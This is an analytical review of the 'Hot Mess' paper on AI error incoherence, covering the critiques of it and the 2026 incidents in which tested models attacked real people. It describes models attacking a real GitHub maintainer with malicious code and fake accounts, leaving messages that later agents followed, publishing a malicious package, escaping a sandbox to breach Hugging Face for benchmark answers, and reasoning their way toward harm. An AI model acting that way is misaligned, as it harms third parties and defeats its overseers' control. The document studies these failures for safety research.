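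A third participant thought that, in one reasonable sense, capable systems are often less coherent. Google is far more capable than it was with fewer than ten employees, but its parts probably work together less well. Someone who learns a textbook's theorems superficially can solve more problems, but the new knowledge is poorly connected to what else they know. The participant suggested "relative coherence" for how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements, and "absolute coherence" for the ability to put many things together at all. By these definitions, Google has lost some relative coherence and gained a great deal of absolute coherence. In Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, one of the three wordings was about something close to relative coherence, and the other two were about having a single consistent goal.

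Even the first row may be too broad. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that the single error-incoherence figure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. An agent that forgets its instructions halfway through a run would benefit from better memory, and one that guesses at an ambiguous instruction should have asked a question, but both could have the same error-incoherence.

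### The objection to the name

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM mainly objected that the paper defines incoherence technically and then draws conclusions that depend on the word's ordinary meaning. He thought readers would see the problem more easily if they struck out every use of "coherence" and "incoherence". The abstract would then report that variance makes up a growing share of error on longer tasks, and any conclusion from this about the pursuit of goals would need a separate argument.

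A commenter compared this with a habit described in a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A researcher builds something out of mathematics or software, names it after a familiar feature of the human mind, experiments on it, and publishes the results as facts about that feature. To justify the name, the researcher would have to show that the construction and the feature are alike in all important respects.

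RobertM said that the broken model, which always gives the same answer, counts as perfectly coherent, and so does a rock. He also described a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost exactly 1, but he saw no reason to conclude that it wouldn't coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests.

David Johnston was unconvinced by the first example, the rock, because the paper is about highly capable systems. He saw little harm in a definition that gives odd results for objects that can do almost nothing, and added that rocks might well be coherent, and wind incoherent, under any reasonable definition. That is a fair reply, but the broken model matters more because it shows that a consistent error need not involve a goal. Capable models make such errors too. When Claude made the same faulty repair to the Astropy library in all five of Mehta's runs,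 it had probably misunderstood the task in the same way each time, which is different from pursuing a rival goal.

One commenter on the post thought the length result was trivial, because harder tasks cause more mistakes while there is no reason to expect more coherent misalignment, so the share of variance has to rise. This assumes that mistakes are always variance and that bias is always misalignment. If longer tasks had mainly led to more mistakes like the Astropy one, error-incoherence would have fallen.

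### What the researchers conceded

In one of the team's two replies, a researcher proposed the name "cross-sample error-consistency" and agreed that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. The researcher listed two other relevant properties that the team had not studied, which are how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single attempt are related to each other ("in-context error consistency"). The researcher also accepted that the team had overstated some of the implications.

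In the longer reply, Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post, called parts of it sloppy, and took the blame. He said the team had misallocated its effort by putting the post together much more hastily than the paper, even though more people would probably spend time on the post. RobertM had suspected that a language model wrote much of the post and that this contributed to its exaggerations.

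Sohl-Dickstein conceded much less about the paper. He agreed that the broken model counts as coherent, but said that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies a training objective and a way to compare the rock's results with it. He also thought the model with tiny bias and larger variance would be much better to have. He wrote that if it pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, that goal would not be consistent "across instances, or across time".

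The experiments support the first part of this better than the second. They compared separate attempts, so they bear on whether different copies of a model would make the same mistake. The other reply says the team did not study the in-context property, which is whether one copy keeps the same goal throughout a long attempt. Sohl-Dickstein referred to the rise in incoherence with longer attempts, but attempts that produce different results may each have followed a single plan throughout.

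A model could pick a goal at random at the start of each attempt and then pursue it competently. Its errors would vary a great deal between attempts, but every attempt would look purposeful. Johnston thought this arrangement would be unstable. He argued that a model that varies in this way must need a lot of information about what its objective is. If it then loses much of its information about what it was doing yesterday, it may choose a different goal today, and the result would be a system that flails despite its abilities. This is a good argument about work that stretches over many sessions without a reliable memory. It is weaker for a single attempt, because the model's earlier output stays in its context and can keep it pursuing the same goal.

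Rare misconduct is a more ordinary version of the same problem. If an agent cheats in 3 percent of its attempts at each task, its error-incoherence is 0.97 on a score that records only whether it cheated. That number is the same whether the cheating was a clumsy accident or a skillful plan. The rule-breaking in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight delay experiment was about as rare, and it produced the highest scores.

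### Do good players count as incoherent?

Johnston also argued that a capable model with a wrong goal should fail consistently, because it can work out the best way to reach that goal and has no reason to choose at random unless random choice is at least as good. A commenter replied that random choice is often the best option. In game theory, a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to several moves and picks among them by chance. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock will lose to an opponent who always plays paper, so the safest strategy is to pick at random, giving each move a one-third chance. The commenter concluded that the paper's definition makes all players who use mixed strategies "heavily 'incoherent'", no matter how well they play.

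Whether this is right depends on what the researcher scores. The paper's abstract defines the measure in terms of variance "in task outcome", and a move isn't an outcome. Suppose a night guard takes a different route through a warehouse each night so that burglars can't predict it. If nothing is ever stolen, a score based on thefts records no error and no variance, however much the routes vary. Similarly, in the software repair tasks, two quite different repairs get the same score if they pass the same tests.

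Scoring outcomes doesn't always settle the matter, because in some games the outcome also depends on luck. The random player of rock-paper-scissors wins, draws and loses equally often against any opponent. With 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the same way of playing gives very different results:

| Score | Target | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The move, as in a multiple-choice question | Rock | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
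| Result of one round | A win | 1 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Average result over 100 rounds | A win in every round | 1 | 0.0067 | 0.007 |
| Average result over 100 rounds | Breaking even | 0 | 0.0067 | 1 |

Nobody can guarantee a better average than breaking even, so the last target is the sensible one. Measured against it, the player makes almost no error, and all of that error is variance. The objection is therefore wrong that varied moves always count as incoherence. Part of it still holds, because a player can have a high error-incoherence and still play excellently. A chess program that beats an opponent in 99 of 100 games has an error-incoherence of 0.99 on a win-or-lose score, and it would have the same value if it played the same opening every time.

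The objection has little force against the paper's multiple-choice results, because there is no opponent to outwit and a model that knows the right answer gains nothing by sometimes choosing another. The objection applies much better to the open-ended safety questions, where the researchers measured how much the text of the answers varied. For example, an assistant that should give neutral advice about insurance might steer every customer to the same company, using different arguments for each. The texts would vary a lot, even though the failure would be completely consistent if measured by which company the customers chose.

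The same commenter pointed out that variety can also be valuable in itself. A model that wrote the same story every time would be largely useless for creative writing. Here, too, a model's outputs can vary while it consistently does what the user wants. When Sohl-Dickstein described the revised blog post, he wrote that the measure is separate from "how self-consistent successful trajectories are", so the researchers don't count this kind of variety as incoherence.

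### What the revisions changed

The critique preserved the blog post's original section on implications for AI safety, so it is possible to compare the two versions:

| Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|
| "Our results are evidence" | "Our results are a piece of evidence" |
| "Variance dominates on complex tasks" | "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks" |
| "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
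| "This shifts alignment priorities" | "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking" |
| "Unpredictability is still dangerous" | "Limitations of our framework" |

Most of these changes bring the wording closer to the evidence. The experiments measured length more directly than complexity, and none tested for supercoherence, the extreme consistency of purpose that Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay was about. The revised post also says that the researchers care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they occur.

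Two changes are less clearly improvements. Hägele and colleagues originally wrote that making models larger doesn't reliably reduce incoherence "on hard problems". They dropped those three words, so the sentence now also covers easy problems, where larger models' errors did become more consistent. The last change in the table replaced a warning that incoherent AI isn't safe AI, and that industrial accidents can cause serious harm, with an admission about open-ended goals and hidden objectives. The admission is useful, but readers who take the post as reassurance no longer see the warning that would have corrected them.

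The revised introduction still describes incoherence as "unpredictable, self-undermining behavior that doesn't optimize for any consistent objective". That phrase combines three rows of the earlier table, but the team measured only the first. The revised post also calls the measure "error incoherence", which is a clearer name for what the team measured. But RobertM's main complaint was about the inference about goals that Hägele and colleagues draw in the paper's abstract and conclusion, and the new name doesn't support that inference.

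### Testing preferences directly

Another way to look for stable goals is to ask a model what it prefers. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and an agent's preferences fit the function if the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. No utility function fits someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. They might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the drink they started with.

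However, the idea is empty without some restriction. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses an objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, which starts from the observation that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Even a creature that only twitches maximizes a function that gives the highest value to those twitches. By the same reasoning, a model that answers A, then C, then B could be said to want that sequence. A test therefore has to specify in advance which outcomes the preferences are about.

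Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering*, published in February 2025. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and had language models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model which simply favored the first option would come out as indifferent. Then they fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and

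chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities 1 apart and variances of 1, the model should choose the better one 76 percent of the time.

The researchers found that larger models had more coherent preferences. More capable models chose more decisively, and the fitted functions predicted their choices better. For the largest models, circular preferences, like the one about drinks, appeared in less than 1 percent of the sets of three outcomes, compared with 25 percent for a model that chose at random.

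This finding can be compatible with the *Hot Mess* result, because the two measures can easily disagree about the same model. If a safety test counts the preferred outcome in the pair with the 76 percent preference as the aligned answer, the model will give the other answer in 24 percent of its attempts. Its error-incoherence on that question is 0.76, even though its choices fit a utility function perfectly. This kind of utility function predicts some inconsistency between attempts whenever two outcomes are close in value.

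However, a study from June 2026 found no such rise in preference coherence with scale within a family of models, and it found a larger role for reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues had compared models from different developers and used MMLU scores as their main indicator of scale. Models with higher scores tend to be larger, but also newer and differently trained. Both results could therefore be right if size alone does not make preferences more orderly but something else that usually comes with higher scores does. Hägele and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they used size in place of intelligence.

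Orderly preferences also don't amount to a goal. A person can rank 500 holiday destinations without contradicting themselves and never book a trip. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by giving models open-ended decisions and checking whether they picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so in more than 60 percent of cases, which shows a connection between stated preferences and decisions, but the decisions were still written answers. A good fit also doesn't mean that the preferences are wrong, because a model that reliably prefers what its developers intended would fit a utility function as well as any other.

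Evidence of a wrong goal would have to come from what a model brings about across different situations. Part of the *Hot Mess* method could help here, because under squared error, changing the target changes the bias of a model's outcomes but not their variance. *Hot Mess* measured bias only from the intended result. If researchers also measured it from other results, a model with a stable wrong goal should repeatedly come close to one of them, even after someone changes the task so that its old approach no longer works. The insurance assistant would clearly show this pattern, because its customers would keep ending up with the same company however its arguments changed.

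## Does the result predict how more capable AI will fail?

Nobody can test an AI that doesn't exist yet, so the paper's prediction rests on an argument:

1. The longer a model reasons or acts, the larger the share of its error that comes from variance.
2. Making a model larger doesn't reliably make its errors on the same task more consistent.
3. People will give more capable models longer tasks.
4. When those models fail, their failures will therefore be less consistent than those of current models.
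5. Such failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

The result applies to more capable AI only if the length of a task matters in itself. If inconsistency depended only on how hard a task is for a particular model, a better model might do a long task as consistently as a weaker model does a short one. The GPQA results suggest that length does matter. Qwen3 models of all sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, and Hägele and colleagues found that the larger models didn't reason for significantly longer or shorter than the others. But GPQA consists of exam questions, which are very different from a project that takes weeks.

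The link between length and inconsistency may come from the questions instead of the models, as *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues, but that would weaken the explanation more than the prediction. If long tasks give every solver more ways to go wrong, they will probably give more capable AI more ways to go wrong too.

The last step, from inconsistent failures to accidents, is a matter of definition. Hägele and colleagues equate consistent failures with misalignment and inconsistent ones with industrial accidents in the caption of their opening figure. But an accident can be consistent. If a factory's pressure gauge always reads too low, its boiler will overheat every time the pressure rises, although nobody wants it to. If an AI always misread the gauge in the same way, its error would be all bias, and the result would still be an industrial accident.

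Whether an AI fails consistently matters for safeguards. If three independent checks each miss one random error in ten, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. But an AI that looks for a gap in the checks and finds one can use it every time, and an unintended error that happens to fall into the gap can also get through every time. One commenter on the February critique had long expected AI failures to look like industrial accidents, and thought that STAMP and STPA could reduce the risk. These safety engineering methods look for missing or faulty controls in a whole system, not just parts that might break.

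### Are coherent agents rare?

Hägele and colleagues give two reasons to expect inconsistency from capable models, but their experiments don't test either as an explanation. One is that language models are dynamical systems, meaning systems whose next state follows from their current state by some rule, like a pendulum or the weather. In a language model, each token it writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one. An optimizer is a system whose steps keep bringing it closer to a goal. Developers have to train a language model both to act like an optimizer and to aim at what they want. The researchers don't know whether acting like an optimizer or having the intended aim will prove more robust as models grow.

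Hägele and colleagues add that optimizers of a fixed goal have "measure zero" among dynamical systems. This means a system picked at random has no chance of being one, just as a dart with an infinitely fine point has no chance of landing on a given line. In their blog post, they also write that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the system can move.

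In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM left the rebuttal to a language model, Claude Opus 4.5. Claude replied that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic have measure zero too, but language models do both. It added that developers don't pick systems at random, because training pushes a model towards useful behavior. Sohl-Dickstein agreed with all of this and said the point was that almost every interesting property takes hard work to build into a system.

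That concession greatly weakens the argument. Optimizers with the right goal are a subset of all optimizers, so they must be at least as rare. Their rarity is therefore no reason to think that training will produce an AI with the right goal before it produces one that competently pursues some goal or other. Measure zero also applies only to perfect optimizers. Training could still produce a near-perfect one, just as a dart has a real chance of landing within a centimeter of the line, and an AI doesn't have to optimize perfectly to be dangerous.

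RobertM also pointed out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that solve very difficult problems over long periods. A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay had similarly argued that incoherent AIs will lose to coherent ones in the marketplace, and perhaps already in training. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the companies are trying to reduce total error and put no meaningful pressure on how that error divides between bias and variance. He wanted to know what the remaining failures of an extremely capable but imperfect model would look like. On this view, AI could become excellent at long projects and its rare failures could still be inconsistent. This position is logically consistent, but the rarity of optimizers isn't evidence for it.

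RobertM linked to an article with reasons to think that training produces optimizers more easily than it produces other properties. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model trained until it makes no errors would be a perfect optimizer and also fit the training goal perfectly. But this holds only for situations that occur in training. The video game agent that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin made no errors as long as the coin was in its usual place.

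### Does variance build up faster than bias?

The researchers' other reason is that variance usually accumulates over a run unless something corrects it. This is true, but consistent errors accumulate as well, and without correction they do so faster. Suppose every step pushes an agent off course by a random amount with variance 1, plus a constant 0.1 in the same direction. The random pushes partly cancel each other out, while the constant ones add up. After n steps,

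bias² = 0.01 × n² and variance = n

The table gives the resulting error-incoherence, and also what happens if the agent removes a tenth of its accumulated deviation before each new step:

| Steps | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.84 |

Without correction, the longest runs end up far off course, almost always in the same direction. With correction, bias, variance and the ratio between them all level off. Error-incoherence rose with length in the experiments, but it doesn't in either of these cases. Accumulation can explain why long runs go wrong more often, but not why their failures become less consistent.

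A different mechanism might keep variance ahead of bias. If an early random choice commits an agent to one plan, all its later steps may push in that plan's direction. Variance between runs then also grows with the square of the number of steps and can stay larger than bias. The two runs on the Django bug are consistent with this mechanism, since they diverged at a single word and then searched in different places.

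### When the training objective is wrong

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. Mesa bias is the model's departure from its training objective, and specification bias is that objective's departure from what the developers intended. The name "mesa bias" comes from "mesa-optimizer", a term for a model that training has turned into an optimizer, possibly with a goal of its own.

The researchers expect variance and mesa bias to approach zero as models become more capable. There is no reason to expect specification bias to shrink, because a better learner only gets closer to the wrong objective. For example, a more capable version of the medical assistant trained on user satisfaction would reassure sick people more convincingly.

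This has a surprising effect on the prediction. Suppose the first generation of a model has a mesa bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09, and each new generation divides both by three. The table compares the error-incoherence of these models when the training objective is exactly right and when it has a specification bias of 0.05:

| Generation | Objective exactly right | Objective slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|
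| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

With the slightly wrong objective, errors become less consistent at first, as the accident prediction would suggest, but then become more consistent. By the seventh generation, the total error has fallen to little more than 1 percent of its original size, but almost all the remaining error is consistent. Someone who had measured only the first three generations would have expected errors to keep becoming less consistent.

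The accident prediction therefore depends on how well developers can specify what they want. On a multiple-choice test, the answer key does this nearly perfectly. For most work people give to AI, developers rely on substitutes such as user ratings or automatic tests, few of which match their intentions exactly.

The same reasoning explains why the researchers consider reward hacking and goal misspecification relatively more important. RobertM objected that this conclusion relies on their claim about model size, which he thinks their own results contradict. The example above works without that claim, as long as capability reduces the other kinds of error and leaves specification bias unchanged. The advice about research priorities therefore has better support than the prediction about accidents.

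Critics will dispute that mesa bias goes to zero. Mesa bias includes errors from a lack of ability, which should fade as models improve. But it also includes pursuing a goal that nobody trained the model to have, and greater ability doesn't obviously remove such a goal.

### Could a dangerous model look like a hot mess?

Sohl-Dickstein was fairly relaxed about RobertM's hypothetical model with a tiny bias and a larger variance. That is reasonable if the bias is spread evenly over everything the model does, but less reasonable if it is concentrated in a few situations.

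A hypothetical model slips at random in one task out of a thousand. In one task out of a million, it has a chance to copy itself to a computer that its developers don't control, and it always does. Its error-incoherence over all tasks is 0.998. The measure gives every failure the same weight, so a misspelled name counts as much as an escape.

A deceptive model would be harder still to recognize. RobertM complained that the paper more or less assumes away "deceptive schemers", models that behave well until they can safely act on a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, saying that a schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures" because it will consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want. RobertM was thinking of the earlier testing stage, and wrote in the comments that schemers would look incoherent but friendly then.

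RobertM is right about what a test would detect before the eventual failure, though Sohl-Dickstein is right about how to classify that failure. Suppose a model gives the intended answer to every test question, except for a random slip in one attempt out of a hundred. Scored right or wrong, its error-incoherence is 0.99 whether it is honest or deceptive, because a deceptive model's bias appears only in situations the test leaves out. The paper's safety questions are especially easy for a deceptive model to pass, because they are about the model's own attitudes and the wanted answer is usually obvious.

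Sohl-Dickstein himself described this danger in 2023, when he wrote that a coherent AI with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the difference mattered, whereas incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development. If he is right, we would expect to see incoherence in today's models whether or not they also have the worse problem of a hidden wrong goal.

### Do accidents by powerful systems matter less?

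In his 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein argued that if smarter machines are less coherent, people should worry less about an existential threat from misaligned AI. In a comment that RobertM considers a sufficient refutation, gwern restated the argument with amoebas in place of humans and humans in place of AI. Amoebas behave far more consistently than people do, yet people kill huge numbers of them by pouring bleach down a drain, usually without thinking about them. The survey's raters also placed the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, but its laws still bind millions of people.

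According to gwern, an argument for safety would have to show that incoherence grows fast enough to offset the growth in power. That is difficult, because most ways of estimating an AI's power already take its incoherence into account. For example, if forecasters judge a system by the projects it finishes, their estimate is already lower because of the projects it left unfinished through incoherence.

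gwern also compared the problem to insurance. A company with 10,000 independent policies has steadier losses, as a percentage, than one with 100. In money, however, its typical deviation from the expected loss is ten times as large. In the same way, an AI's failures could become rarer and less purposeful while the worst of them become more destructive.

This objection is stronger against the 2023 essay than against the 2026 paper. Hägele and colleagues predict accidents without claiming that they will be small, and the amoebas killed by bleach do die in something like an accident. But gwern's examples undermine the comfort a reader might take from the word "accident". An industrial accident usually damages only one plant and its surroundings because the plant itself is limited in size.

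### Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

David Johnston made the best case that the paper's measurements bear on the larger debate. He connected them to what Nate Soares calls the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects that AI systems will at some point become very capable in areas far beyond their training, but that their alignment won't carry over to those areas.

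Johnston reasoned that if ability carries over better than alignment, training would have produced a system that is generally good at getting things done, without firmly settling what it should do. He had argued that a capable system with a wrong goal fails consistently, so this system's errors would be mostly bias. If alignment carries over as well as ability does, the remaining failures are mistakes, which could be random or depend on irrelevant details, and nothing would make them consistent. High variance and low bias in a very capable model would therefore be evidence against the thesis that ability carries over better. Johnston thought the direction of this evidence was fairly clear but didn't know how strong it was.

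The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely high variance is if the thesis is false than if it is true. Someone who gives the thesis a 50 percent chance, and thinks high variance is twice as likely if it is false, should lower that figure to 33 percent after seeing high variance. For the models in the paper, however, we would expect similar results either way. Soares's turn comes when systems excel far outside their training, whereas the models of early 2025 were answering exam questions and fixing bugs in well-known software, so someone who believes in the turn would also expect them to make ordinary mistakes. The results should therefore hardly change anyone's mind, although the same measurement could be informative with much more capable models on unfamiliar tasks.

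RobertM asked whether he should now consider a misaligned superintelligence that isn't a deceptive schemer less likely, adding that he had never thought it very likely. Johnston replied that this would be the wrong lesson, because evidence that alignment keeps up with ability makes every kind of misaligned superintelligence less likely, including schemers. His logic is right, but it supports that conclusion only if the evidence is good.

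An opposing thesis is that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. *Sharp left turn discourse* summarizes the disagreement. Optimists argue that if an AI is robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient, this motivation can guide it in many kinds of situations. Pessimists ask whether the AI has that motivation at all.

The answer may depend on how developers train their models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a text that sets out how a model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced harmful behavior by agents. If a change in training can alter how alignment generalizes, it may also alter the mix of bias and variance from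 one generation of models to the next, independently of capability.

### From small models to superintelligence

RobertM objected to two extrapolations, one from tiny models to superintelligence and the other from trend lines to the way a superintelligence thinks. Sohl-Dickstein answered that modern AI's progress has come from this kind of extrapolation. Researchers found that error falls along a smooth curve as models grow, and such curves have often held from toy systems to capable ones. He trusts measured relationships between the parts of the error more than thought experiments about superintelligence.

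The impressive record he refers to is for total error, which training directly reduces. By his own account, nobody is optimizing the mix of bias and variance, and that mix is much harder to extrapolate. A small error in the measured slopes can reverse the forecast. Suppose a model has an error-incoherence of 0.5 and later models are a million times larger. Error-incoherence rises to 0.67 if the exponent for variance is 0.05 smaller than the one for squared bias, and falls to 0.33 if it is 0.05 larger.

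The trend may also reverse at some level of intelligence. One commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay expected AI systems to start making themselves more coherent only once they were well above the average human in intelligence, because only then would they see that coherence helps them reach their goals. The commenter disliked holding a belief that no experiment could test at the time. Sohl-Dickstein wrote the essay partly to object that many ideas about AI risk are supported only by long written arguments, and he warned that researchers in fields without experiments or formal proofs go wrong without noticing.

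He wrote that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, it would be a warning that the more frightening kind of misalignment was becoming more likely. Hägele and colleagues have released their code and data, so researchers can already look for this. They could use the curves from the 2025 models to predict the error-incoherence of the much more capable 2026 models on the same kinds of task, and then measure it.

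## Do the AI incidents of 2026 fit the prediction?

In 2026, AI models being tested attacked real people and companies in several incidents. These models were much more capable than those Hägele and colleagues had measured, so their failures are an early check on the prediction that capable AI will fail more by accident than by pursuing a wrong goal.

Nobody can tell from a single incident whether a failure is bias or variance. With only one attempt, that attempt is the average, so the formula would count the whole error as bias, even if the model would behave perfectly the next hundred times. To tell the two apart, investigators have to run the model repeatedly from the same starting point and count the outcomes.

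Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, both did this. They published how often the models attacked and offered explanations. The error-incoherence figures below apply the *Hot Mess* formula to their counts. The investigators did not calculate these figures or sort the cases into accident, reward hacking or untrained goal.

### The attack on a software project

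In July, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offers only to selected partners, to retrieve a protected piece of data (the "flag") from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's general products were off.

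The challenge's intended methods did not work. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model then wrongly assumed that a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, belonged to the network. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

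Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in ten runs. Nine of those were by Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, so its misconduct recurred, but only in about a fifth of its runs.

The results change when the attempts start later. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the worst run from a point before the attack. Mythos 5 attacked in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. UK AISI's researchers started their replays just before the model submitted its code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe editing the model's notes to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real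 person with no part in the test. The model attacked in every replay they observed, even with 16 such edits.

| Where the attempts started | Attempts that broke the limits | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the challenge | 21% | 0.79 |
| Before the attack | 83% | 0.17 |
| Just before submitting the code, with 16 edits | 100% | 0 |
| After the attack had begun | 98% | 0.02 |

The rows come from different experiments, and the first counts any unsanctioned action, so the exact figures aren't comparable. The 43 runs also weren't fully independent. Thubron reports that Mythos 5 left public messages with instructions for other agents taking the test, and that later agents found and followed them.

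Still, the first row differs greatly from the others. The failure is mostly variance when measured from the start, because most runs never went wrong in this way, but almost all bias when measured from a later point. This fits the idea that an early choice, made partly by chance, commits an agent to a plan that it then follows steadily. It doesn't fit the idea that the agent gets distracted from its task.

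Warnings also worked better before the attack than after it had begun. When Anthropic's researchers edited the notes before the attack to say that it could harm real people, the share of replays with an attack fell from 83 to 13 percent, Infobae reports. Once the attack had begun, explicit evidence that the developers were real raised the share of replays in which the model stopped from 2 to only 5 percent. UK AISI got a stronger effect by adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

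### Mistakes that all lean one way

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by saying that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants.

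Careless reasoning should sometimes produce a bad argument for the right conclusion, which here was that the maintainer was real. But none of the invalid arguments supported that conclusion, and all of them were for carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they warn that this is hard to establish. Anthropic also concluded that the model pursued no goals of its own.

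The attack therefore served the assigned task as the model understood it, though it could not actually have helped, because the project had nothing to do with the network. The attack's aim fits reward hacking, since the test was meant to measure skill at breaking into one simulated network, and deceiving a stranger instead would defeat that purpose. UK AISI had already been counting any action outside a test's scope as cheating. The model's mistake about whose project it was looks more like an accident, and nothing in the published evidence points to an untrained goal.

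Asking the model about its intentions would not have revealed the problem. From the same starting points, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer. After about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, yet it attacked when it resumed the task. Five of the six other models in this experiment showed the same gap between answers and actions to some degree. This limits what we can learn from the *Hot Mess* safety questions, which recorded models' answers about their attitudes, because a model could give the right answer every time and still do the opposite twenty hours into a job.

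### A hundred other challenges

UK AISI also tested whether the attack was a one-off. Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated hacking challenges in which the model had already failed several times, and measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When it didn't try, they looked in its reasoning for the main reason it held back.

| Model | Attempts with an attack | Highest possible error-incoherence | Main reason for holding back |
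|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 0.40 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 0.68 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 0.92 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 0.93 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 0.99 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 0.997 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | – | Out of scope or harmful |

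On a pass-or-fail score like this one, error-incoherence can't exceed the success rate, so at least 60 percent of Mythos 5's error must be bias. For models that seldom attacked, the averages are consistent with almost any share of bias, because they don't show whether the attacks were concentrated in a few challenges or spread over all of them.

Mythos 5 is the clearest case against the prediction, since it failed most often and most of its error was consistent. The later Anthropic models attacked much less, but they were also better at recognizing that the challenge was a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of its attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

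### When the test was online by mistake

Anthropic had four incidents of its own, in hacking challenges built by an outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In September, Anthropic published an in-depth assessment of three of the incidents, which were quite different from one another.

In one, Mythos 5 had decided by about its 70th action to publish a malicious software package, and it first did so at about its 1,400th. An agent that drops its aims easily would have given up long before then. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. When Anthropic later re-created the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time.

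Anthropic also tested the effect of a message, sent partway through the run, reminding the model to leave everything outside the task alone. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since then. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. If failing to stop counts as the error, error-incoherence falls from 0.90 to 0.40 over those three turns. The failure becomes more consistent as the model continues, which is the opposite of the length result in *Hot Mess*, although a few turns after a reminder are not really comparable to a longer task.

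In the second incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. The company shared its name with the fictional target, and the model took it to be part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This looks like a consistent accident, like the boiler with the faulty pressure gauge. But Anthropic found the four runs by searching for attacks, so they don't show how often the model avoided the mistake.

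In the third incident, an internal research model broke into outside systems, then stopped when it recognized that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model continued the attack most of the time, and Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck. Without the replays, it would have seemed that the model was merely confused and would reliably stop once it recognized that the systems were real.

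### Hugging Face and other real websites

The incident caused by OpenAI's models had the most obvious goal. Thubron writes that during testing in July, the models escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to get the answers to a benchmark. The campaign lasted more than four days and also compromised accounts on four other services.

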